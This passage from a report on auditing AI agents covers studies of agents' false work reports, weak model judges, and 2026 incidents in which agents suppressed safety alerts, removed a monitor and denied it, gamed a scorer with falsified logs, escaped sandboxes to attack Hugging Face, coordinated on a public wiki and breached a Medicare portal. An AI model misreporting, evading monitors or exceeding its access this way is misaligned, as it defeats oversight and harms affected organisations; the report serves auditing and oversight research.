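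The protections also don't show that every action has an entry. For example, the call that marked the invoice as paid was never logged, so there was no entry to hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. In their system, a missing epoch would leave a visible break, but if the recorder never received an event, the remaining events would still form a valid chain.

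They suggest running the software that passes on tool calls inside a trusted execution environment, which is isolated hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. An auditor could then check that the operator hadn't replaced this software with a version that skips the recorder. This would make omissions harder, although an attacker might steal the hardware's key or bypass the environment. Figuera suggests that selected services publish a receipt every few seconds, even when the agent hasn't called them, so that a gap would suggest interference. The operator might block those receipts too, and neither paper implements its proposal.

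### The ranking of evidence in financial auditing

ISA 500 is the international counterpart of *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which publishes ISA 500, is revising it, partly to reflect the growing use of technology. The IAASB (2026) released its proposals in August for comment until 15 December, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final text, so the existing standard still applies. The ranking below comes from New Zealand's edition, XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), which presents the ranking as generalisations with important exceptions.

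| Evidence is more reliable when | In the purchasing run |
|---|---|
| It comes from an independent source outside the company | The bank's record of two debits outranks the harness's "accepted" |
| The company has effective controls over its internal records | The harness's log gains weight if the auditor has tested who can change it |
| The auditor obtains it directly | A reply from the bank outranks the company's account of that reply |
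| It is in documentary form and not oral | A stored approval outranks a manager's memory of giving one |
| It is an original and not a copy | The bank's own file outranks a screenshot of it |

A hash chain can show that a company hasn't changed its log since a certain time, but not that the log was accurate when the company's software wrote it. An independent record, such as a bank's ledger of the agent's payments, helps check this. The bank keeps the ledger for its own purposes, and a fault in the software that runs the agent won't affect it. If the log and the ledger agree, either the payments happened as recorded or both records are wrong in the same way, which is unlikely unless the company and the bank colluded.

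The standard also includes a test for omissions. Auditors who suspect that a company has understated its debts start from evidence that would exist even if a debt went unrecorded, such as suppliers' statements and later payments, and look for the matching entries. Checking only the recorded debts would not reveal the missing ones. An auditor of the purchasing agent could likewise start from the bank's debits and look for a tool call behind each one.

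Financial auditing's rules for weighing evidence fit agent records poorly in several ways. Auditors prefer documents to oral statements, which would give too much weight to an agent's closing message, such as "Paid as approved." Although that message is written and dates from the time of the event, an auditor should treat it like an employee's answer to a question. Auditors also prefer originals to copies, but this matters much less for digital records because a copy with a matching hash is as good as the original.

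Outside sources can be less independent than they appear. If the agent typed "invoice 2210, approved" into the payment's reference field, the bank's records would contain those words only because the agent wrote them. The standard warns auditors to consider whether a source is knowledgeable and whether the company can influence it. With agents, auditors need to ask both questions about each field, because the bank can confirm the amount but not the approval. They also need to ask them about suppliers, since one technology company may provide the model, store the log and run the service that the agent called.

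Financial auditors also aim for reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. A stray €700 payment would rarely qualify at a large company. But someone investigating an agent may care about a single action, such as deleting a database, and a sample of the log that omits that action is useless to them.

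The biggest difference from payments is that many of an agent's actions involve no other party. When an agent reads a confidential file on the company's own server, no bank or supplier has a matching entry, so the auditor has to rely on the operator's log and on tests of the controls around it.

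## How far can an agent's own account of its work be trusted?

People often read an agent's closing message without opening the log. A developer may accept a coding agent's work after reading the summary and glancing at a few changed files. A second agent continuing the task may start from the same summary. Four studies from 2026 compared what agents claimed with other evidence of what they had done. Three used real sessions between developers and coding agents, and one used simulated tasks.

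### False claims in ordinary reports

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working with coding agents. The researchers picked 500 sessions at random, found one complete report in each of 467, and kept the 435 that clearly fell within the study's scope. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went identifiably beyond what the records established, but not merely because a test was missing.

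Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Yang and colleagues use these figures to describe their sample, not to estimate the rate for all of SWE-chat. The true share in the sample could be higher, because there wasn't enough evidence to settle some claims. The figure also gives a miscounted list of files the same weight as a fix that never reached its users.

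The study's four categories of error come from different material. Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 earlier annotations of inaccurate self-reporting and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They could classify 339 claims, some in more than one category.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had sent the code to the wrong destination |
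| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for silent playback, but its observations did not isolate that component as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported that its fix was live and healthy, but the health check concerned the previous version |

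These percentages cover only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted. Overstated success may be the most common type partly because users easily notice it when they try a feature and it fails. But a quick check can miss a false report when part of it is true. The 225 tests did pass, but the agent wrongly concluded from that result that the work was "Done". The purchasing agent's "paid as approved" was also partly true, because it had made the payments, but without real approval.

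Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time (medians: 3 messages and 5.57 minutes). The recorded time excludes the gaps in which the user read, thought or tested something, so it doesn't measure human effort. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. Yang and colleagues did not match the two groups by the state of the task, so some of the difference may reflect annoyance at broken software rather than at the agent's reports.

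Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied a larger set of 20,574 sessions. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work, and kept 16,118 of them. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of these episodes. Because the episodes cover only problems that developers raised, this figure doesn't directly measure the share of sessions or reports with a false claim. In 27.56% of the self-reporting episodes, the agent had also broken a constraint the developer had set, for instance by reporting a required condition as met when it was not.

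Agents rarely fixed problems unless a developer objected. Of the 1,504 episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem unprompted in 2.99% and after an objection in 91.49%.

Tang and colleagues also found that self-reporting problems made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The total number of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so the growing share does not mean that false reports became more common. When they analysed code editors and command-line tools separately, the increase was not statistically significant in either. Some of the trend may be due to command-line sessions, which became more common in the later data and have a larger share of self-reporting problems among their episodes.

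### What reports leave out

A summary has to omit things, so an incomplete report isn't necessarily false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much agents omit, using 5,851 SWE-chat sessions with 355,942 tool calls. They extracted the claims from each final message and matched them to actions in the log. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

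Much of this result comes from reports being far shorter than the logs. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated eight files" counts as a reference to one action. Four claims can therefore cover at most 4/59 of the log, or 6.8%, however good the report is.

The study's second measure has a similar ceiling. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the final message and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. They scored the list with F1, which balances how much of the list was right against how much of the log it covered. The average was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. A reader who named four actions correctly in a session of 59 would score 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59) = 0.13. The low scores show that nobody can reconstruct a run from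 its closing message, but the messages may still have been good summaries.

An omission matters when the missing fact would have changed the reader's decision. The purchasing agent could reasonably leave out that it opened the invoice, but the finance team needed to know about the blocked payment of €1,400. In the SWE-chat logs, 1,148 of the 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders. An auditor would find it more useful to know how many of those 1,148 actions the reports mentioned than how many of all the actions they mentioned.

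Operators who try to reduce false claims also have to avoid encouraging omissions. Yang and colleagues note that a score based only on the absence of false claims favours an agent that says less. They propose testing a scoring system on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one so hedged that it hides real progress. An operator could also list the events that every report must mention, such as blocked attempts, changes to permissions or monitoring, and outcomes that nobody has checked. The purchasing agent could have followed such a rule in one line: "Two payments of €700 accepted by the payment tool; no approval found; bank ledger not checked."

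### Do reports drift towards the plan?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether an agent's report resembles the plan it stated beforehand more than the work it actually did. They sorted planned steps, executed actions and reported claims into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

Divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the same order ÷ all planned steps)

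A second index, repair, is the share of reported steps that match the plan in order minus the share that match the log in order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but doesn't run the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1/3. Both reported steps match the plan but only one matches the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

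In the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median repair index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). It was typically negative when agents followed their plans exactly and positive when they departed furthest from them.

Part of this rise follows from the definitions. If the log contains the whole plan in order, any part of the report that fits the plan also fits the log, so repair can't be positive when divergence is zero. Some of the drift could also come from how Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich classified the data, because they sorted plans and reports by their wording but actions by the tool and command. In one of their examples, text searches run from the command line counted as executing commands, while a written statement about searching would count as reading. An agent that planned a search,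 ran it from the command line and reported it accurately could therefore appear to have abandoned its plan and then reported the plan anyway. Drift is plausible, but the study doesn't establish how much of the measured drift is real.

### False success in simulated tasks

The session studies depend on someone reading the records or objecting to a claim. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used simulated tasks in which a program checks the final state of the database. A run is a false success if the agent claims to have completed the task but the check shows that it did not.

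The larger data set, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs, and 616 of those failures (36%) were false successes, or 6% of all runs. False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecoms tasks.

The second data set, AppWorld, simulates everyday apps such as shopping and music. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs in which a coding agent had recorded its own result. The agent had recorded "success" in 75.8% of them. The models in this data set, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are old, so the rate may not apply to current agents. Advani excluded two other agent designs because they recorded "success" whenever they finished. Any "completed" field that an agent fills in should be checked for this fault, because a field that always has the same value contains no information.

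Advani suggests that the telecoms rate may have been low because the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, which discouraged false claims. The evidence is thin, since only one domain worked this way and it had only 15 false successes. If the explanation is right, receipts from the affected service might reduce false claims as well as expose them.

### How independent are the studies?

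The three session studies share data, so they can't count as three separate confirmations. Only Advani's data are separate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the SWE-chat collection. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from it and the other 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. Yang and colleagues sampled their 435 reports from SWE-chat and built their error categories from annotations by Tang and colleagues.

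SWE-chat's sample is also narrow. It contains only sessions that developers chose to publish, and 82.9% of them came from Claude Code. All the session evidence concerns coding, where a report can describe dozens of edits and tests. A purchasing agent has fewer actions to summarise and works with different tools, so its reports could be more or less accurate. Advani's customer-service tasks are closer to the invoice case, but their customers and companies are simulated.

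### Using a model to check the claims

Checking every claim against a log takes people a long time, so an operator might give the job to another language model. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried this and report that it failed validation. Simple rules first matched claims to the file names and commands in the log. A language model then judged whether the log supported the claims that the rules could not match. A human also judged 99 of these claims without seeing the model's answers.

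| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The model and the human agreed on 55 claims, or 56%. If each had kept its own number of "supported" verdicts but assigned them at random, they would have agreed on about 45%. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.185, which is very low.

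Most of the disagreements favoured the agent. The model credited 37 of the 63 claims that the human found unsupported, and rejected only 7 of the 36 that the human accepted. An auditor who relied on the model would see only its verdicts, so the accuracy of each verdict matters most. The human rejected 37 of the 66 claims the model credited, so "supported" was wrong more often than right in this sample. "Unsupported" was more reliable, since the human agreed in 26 of 33 cases.

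The rate at which the model wrongly credited unsupported claims in this sample, 37 of 63 (59%), can't be generalized. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich selected claims from each of the model's verdict categories, so their design influenced how many credited and rejected claims the sample contained. If the model's two verdicts were as reliable in ordinary use as in the table, a model that credited 500 of 1,000 claims would credit about 42% of the unsupported ones. If it credited 900, it would credit about 86% of them. The sample also excludes claims that the simple rules had already settled.

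The human's answers weren't always clear-cut either. In an earlier round that allowed a "partial" answer, 77% of judgements were "partial", so the log may have partly supported many of the 63 claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's procedure marked 35.3% of claims overall as unsupported, and they rightly draw no conclusion from that figure.

Advani found a similar weakness in five other models that judged from tau2-bench runs whether the agent had succeeded. Advani measured their AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and no combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as proof of completion. They also gave higher failure scores to runs in which the agent admitted failure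 than to false successes, though both had failed, so ranking agents by these scores would penalise agents that report failure honestly.

Simple statistical software that counted words and phrases did better than the model judges. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best model judge. But half of its alarms were false, and its performance fell sharply when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Advani therefore recommends it only for choosing which runs people should review.

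Yang and colleagues got much better results with FaithDetector, a tool that follows a more detailed procedure. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to identify each checkable claim in a report, compare it with the records and return a verdict with the relevant evidence. The four error categories guide its search. The baseline used the same model and records, but its prompt was a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

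| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims, giving both groups equal weight. The comparison shows that the whole procedure beat a bare request, but not which part helped. FaithDetector still missed 63 unfaithful claims, or 13%. Some of its false alarms came from being too strict. For example, when an agent claimed that an installation had created a certain file, FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, even though that installation normally creates it.

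FaithDetector's score and Advani's also measure different things, because Yang and colleagues took the correct answers from people who had read the same records as the detector, while Advani took them from the state of the database. If a payment tool falsely returned "accepted", FaithDetector and the human annotators could wrongly agree that the payment went through. The studies also used models of different ages and asked them different questions, so their results don't show whether the leniency persists in newer models.

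For an audit, a model is therefore better suited to flagging claims than to clearing them. An operator that uses one should have people check a random sample of its verdicts on the operator's own runs, including the claims it accepted. The operator does not need a model for claims that can be settled by a rule or a query to the affected system.

### The monitoring incidents of October 2026

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases that illustrate the difference between omission and false statement. In both, an agent doing internal programming work weakened a system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its agents.

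In the first case, on 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had instructions not to post messages in a workplace chat application. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the agent eventually applied this instruction to automatic safety alerts and suppressed them. It then told the researcher only that no messages had been sent. This addressed the original instruction but left out what the researcher most needed to know, that the agent had suppressed the alerts.

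In the second case, which OpenAI dates to 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring integration while changing a program to match existing code, and did not mention the removal in its completion report. When the user asked directly, the agent "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor", according to OpenAI's statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it* gives the agent's answer as "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it." If that quotation is accurate, the agent qualified its denial with the word "enabled", which a busy reader could easily miss.

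Comparing the program before and after the change could have settled the matter, but asking the agent again would not have. According to Help Net Security, the agent had replaced a program test that required monitoring with one that required its absence, so a passing test would have confirmed the wrong state.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI did not place either incident in its highest severity class. The company said both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. It acknowledged that it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behaviour". According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI has not determined whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or have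 a tendency to evade monitoring.

### Why a false report need not be a lie

A false statement is a lie only if the model had the correct information and wrote something else in order to mislead. A log and a closing message can show that a claim was false, but they seldom show what information influenced what the model wrote.

False reports can have several ordinary causes. One is mistaking evidence that a check ran for evidence that it found nothing wrong. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a code checker but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed that the checker had examined 236 files, and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error.

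Training may also play a part. Tang and colleagues suggest that current methods may reward correct code and answers that sound complete, while honest reporting is harder to measure and so harder to reward. A model trained this way could learn to end its reports with "all tests pass" because such endings usually scored well, without aiming to deceive the reader. This is still a hypothesis, because their study did not examine how the agents were trained.

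It is unsafe to assume that every false report from an agent is an innocent mistake. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) counts pretending to have completed a task as a simple form of deception. It describes controlled tests, run with the research group Apollo Research, for covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The rate for o3, an older model, was 13% before special training and 0.4% afterwards. OpenAI warns that some of this improvement may reflect models recognising that they were being tested.

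The cause of a false statement matters most when people choose a remedy. If an agent misread a filtered output, engineers can change how the tool presents its results. If a model tends to avoid monitoring, better tool output won't solve the problem, and the operator may have to retrain the model or withdraw it. OpenAI plans to investigate the October incidents by running paired evaluations, rerunning the agents many times from the same point, and examining the models' internal activity. An auditor can record that the agent's statement was false without waiting for those results.

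### What self-reports are good for

An auditor can use an agent's self-report to find the right records. One claim that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand was "All tests pass", from a session whose log contained text searches in test files but no test run. The claim was unsupported, but an auditor could tell from it to look for a test run. Similarly, an auditor who reads "Paid as approved" in the report on the purchasing run knows to check the approvals database as well as the bank's ledger. The self-report helps only with what the agent mentions, so an auditor also needs to search the log for important actions that the report left out.

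The reasons an agent gives can also help, as long as people treat them as hypotheses. A log shows that an agent suppressed alerts but may not show which instruction led to this. OpenAI's account of how its agents interpreted their instructions suggests which instructions to rewrite, and engineers can test this explanation by changing the wording and running the task again. Longer reasoning isn't more reliable. Of the eight model families that Advani compared on tau2-bench, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, had the highest share of false successes among its failures, at 79%. In its written reasoning, it tended to argue that the action should have worked and did not check whether it had.

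Admissions are the most useful kind of self-report, because they identify problems that an operator might otherwise miss. In Advani's customer-service runs, agents acknowledged 753 of the 1,730 failures. If an agent reports that it skipped a test or could not find an approval, the operator has good reason to stop and investigate. But an agent may apologise for an error it did not make, especially when a user insists. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a challenge, and for 56 of them the records were not enough to establish what had happened. Any finding that follows an admission still has to come from the log or the affected system.

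## How did agent records reach decision-makers in the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Earlier that spring and summer, other OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and entered an Australian government health portal. In all three cases someone had records of what the agents had done, but weeks passed before the people who could act on those records understood what had happened. How they found out depended largely on who held the records.

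### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. But they left messages for each other in Artifactory, a repository they could install software from, and eventually reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes the warnings its staff received.

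| Date | What reached OpenAI's staff | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A security alert; responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after Artifactory failed; responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it | Staff took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and closed the known gaps; testing resumed on 7 July |
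| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own infrastructure | Staff investigated and stopped the running ExploitGym tests |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face, blocked the test entirely and went public the next day |

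By 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, responders already had good evidence. They had identified the right test and the message board, and humans decided to let the test continue. But OpenAI acknowledges that during the repairs of 5 and 6 July, neither the message board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. These leaders treated the compromised repository as a security fault to repair, and the tests restarted.

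OpenAI then found its connection to Hugging Face partly by luck. Responders were following up the alert of 19 July, which concerned activity that, according to OpenAI, played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. They examined files that agents had stored with an outside service and found the credentials. Hugging Face replied that its own investigation had already led it to replace two of them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. This shared evidence connected the two investigations a week after the attack ended.

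OpenAI acted quickly once the link was clear. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of unreleased models behind most of the attack, though it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

OpenAI also changed its rules for responding to alerts. Monitors now read agents' reasoning and actions, and the goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The staff on call are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The default was the opposite on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

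OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its search for such behaviour after studying this incident, so the monitoring had an advantage here that it won't have with an unfamiliar failure. An earlier alert also would not have helped if staff had responded as they did in June. The change to the default response therefore seems at least as important as the better monitor.

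### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the records. Two employees of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, four weeks after the parties agreed on terms.

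The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each combining an agent's actions with its written reasoning. From these they concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test, but according to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so a general way to deceive the scorer would have been useful to them. Hiding the answers would address the motive OpenAI describes, while the one METR describes calls for better scoring and solvable tasks.

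OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can illustrate an attack, but they offer little evidence about agents whose behavior the search was not designed to find. After the investigators raised this problem, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for agents that had interacted with the message board. Some of these were also in the first set.

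METR then tested this set for omissions. The investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. Financial auditors test for unrecorded debts in the same way. The test worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. It would miss agents that communicated only through other channels, though the investigators found signs that these channels carried a small share of the traffic.

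In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had made the log show a different command from the one that ran, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a result obtained by cheating. All the false entries that METR found were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out more skilful ones.

The case for preferring an execution trace to a self-report holds only while the agent can't interfere with the software that writes the trace, and these agents had gained control of the machines that ran their commands. Signing the log afterwards would have preserved the false entries too. If an agent has strong hacking skills, the recorder needs to run somewhere the agent can't reach.

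Restarts had erased small parts of many transcripts. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents obtained enough access to alter it. METR saw no successful deletion and thought significant changes were unlikely, but could not rule them out.

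Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than the three investigators could read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, mainly to run GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was also one of the two involved in the attack, so it may have shared the blind spots of the agents it was analyzing. The investigators spot-checked its work but found this hard because both the transcripts and the analysis were difficult to interpret.

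OpenAI and the investigators agreed on terms of access that covered seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of OpenAI's response and any events after 13 July. The report therefore can't establish whether the decision of 27 June was reasonable, although that date fell within the agreed period.

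OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. It limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators kept the right to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and stated that it had removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. They took no payment. They disclosed that the possibility that a critical report would discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced judgement calls during editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

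The investigators' findings are stronger evidence than a company's account of itself. The investigators objected to the first data set and obtained a broader one, and they reported a different motive from the one OpenAI gave. But they could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems or question the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible. An auditor with legal powers could have demanded the June records and interviewed the staff who let the test continue.

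### The wiki that outsiders reconstructed

The first public account of the German wiki incident came from people who had no access to OpenAI's records. The wiki, DSEwiki, was a largely dormant site for software developers that anyone could edit. Agents used it to exchange answers to timed tasks, along with advice on getting around restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers who later studied the wiki found roughly 17,000 posts there, or about 18,000 including other sites. The agents used more than 3,700 names.

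The first successful post on DSEwiki dates from 24 May. According to the programmer Simon Willison's summary of what followed, a volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began deleting them as spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June they noticed the deletions and started keeping backup copies. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

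The moderator deleted the pages, but the wiki's software kept their edit history. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, working with a group called the Nightingale Collective, used that history to rebuild the pages. They published the result on 4 September, 103 days after the first post.

Their evidence showed clearly what the agents had written and when, but less clearly who ran them. Some agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anybody can choose a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which many companies rent. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began to browse the site as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. That timing suggested OpenAI's staff had found the activity and ended it. The attribution to OpenAI became firm only when the company confirmed it on 5 September.

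The posts also left the agents' tasks uncertain. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers thought the agents were probably in a test of hacking ability, whereas SiliconANGLE describes timed web lookup tasks. The edit history could not settle the question because nobody had posted the instructions as such, but OpenAI's transcripts would contain them.

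OpenAI officials knew about the wiki before the researchers published and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. If the visits on 21 June were by staff investigating the posts, OpenAI kept quiet for about eleven weeks. The company said it had treated misaligned behaviour mainly as a research question, to be covered in research publications, and that the wiki resembled behaviour it had already described. By contrast, a breach such as the one at Hugging Face went through the security team, which had an established disclosure process.

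The same kind of record could lead to a public statement within a day or to silence, depending on which department received it. The classification is defensible from OpenAI's side, since nobody had broken into the company or stolen from it, but it ignores the moderator, who spent weeks deleting thousands of posts without any explanation from the company responsible. External rules did not fill the gap either. As The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out, the deadlines in the EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed cover security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki incident does not fit neatly into either category.

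After the report appeared, volunteers kept finding other sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that New York State Assembly member Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. OpenAI immediately promised a public framework for reporting such behaviour by agents.

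### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. No outsider found the breach. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. The dates below are in Australian time and come from government documents set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

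| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
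| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

The evidence sat in OpenAI's storage for 54 days before anyone recognised it. OpenAI found it during a search of past runs that began after the Hugging Face attack, then took another 29 days to tell the agency. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox for security tips, where it waited almost 36 hours.

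The agency acted within five days of receiving the email, but it had not detected the intrusion itself. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not written. Hugging Face, by contrast, had discovered its intruder without help. Once Services Australia knew the date and method, its staff searched its logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI claimed. An affected organisation's records are therefore useful for checking an operator's account even when they did not reveal the intrusion.

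The breached agency, like the operator, may prefer silence. On 18 September, its chief information security officer told a minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Officials had reasons to check their systems before the news broke. But if only the operator and the embarrassed agency hold the evidence, the public has little assurance that either will release it.

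The consequences were larger than the "low" impact the agency first recorded. The government set up a task force, ordered a review of its systems and is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents. OpenAI apologised and changed its practice. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon's promise to notify affected parties "even if we don't fully understand the situation". He told the inquiry that OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. That compares with 83 days for Medicare, but it is a single case reported by the company.

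Some early reports will be wrong and send an agency's staff looking for a problem that isn't there. Early notice of an intrusion is usually still worthwhile, because the affected organisation can close the weakness while the operator works out why its agent used it.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also reviewing older runs, going back to November 2025. Information Age reports that the material amounts to about 50 petabytes, that reviewing it costs more than $500,000 a day, and that OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations worldwide. The review is possible only because OpenAI kept the transcripts. A 90-day retention limit, like the default in Microsoft's governance toolkit, would have deleted most of them before the review began.

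### Rerunning old failures before restoring access

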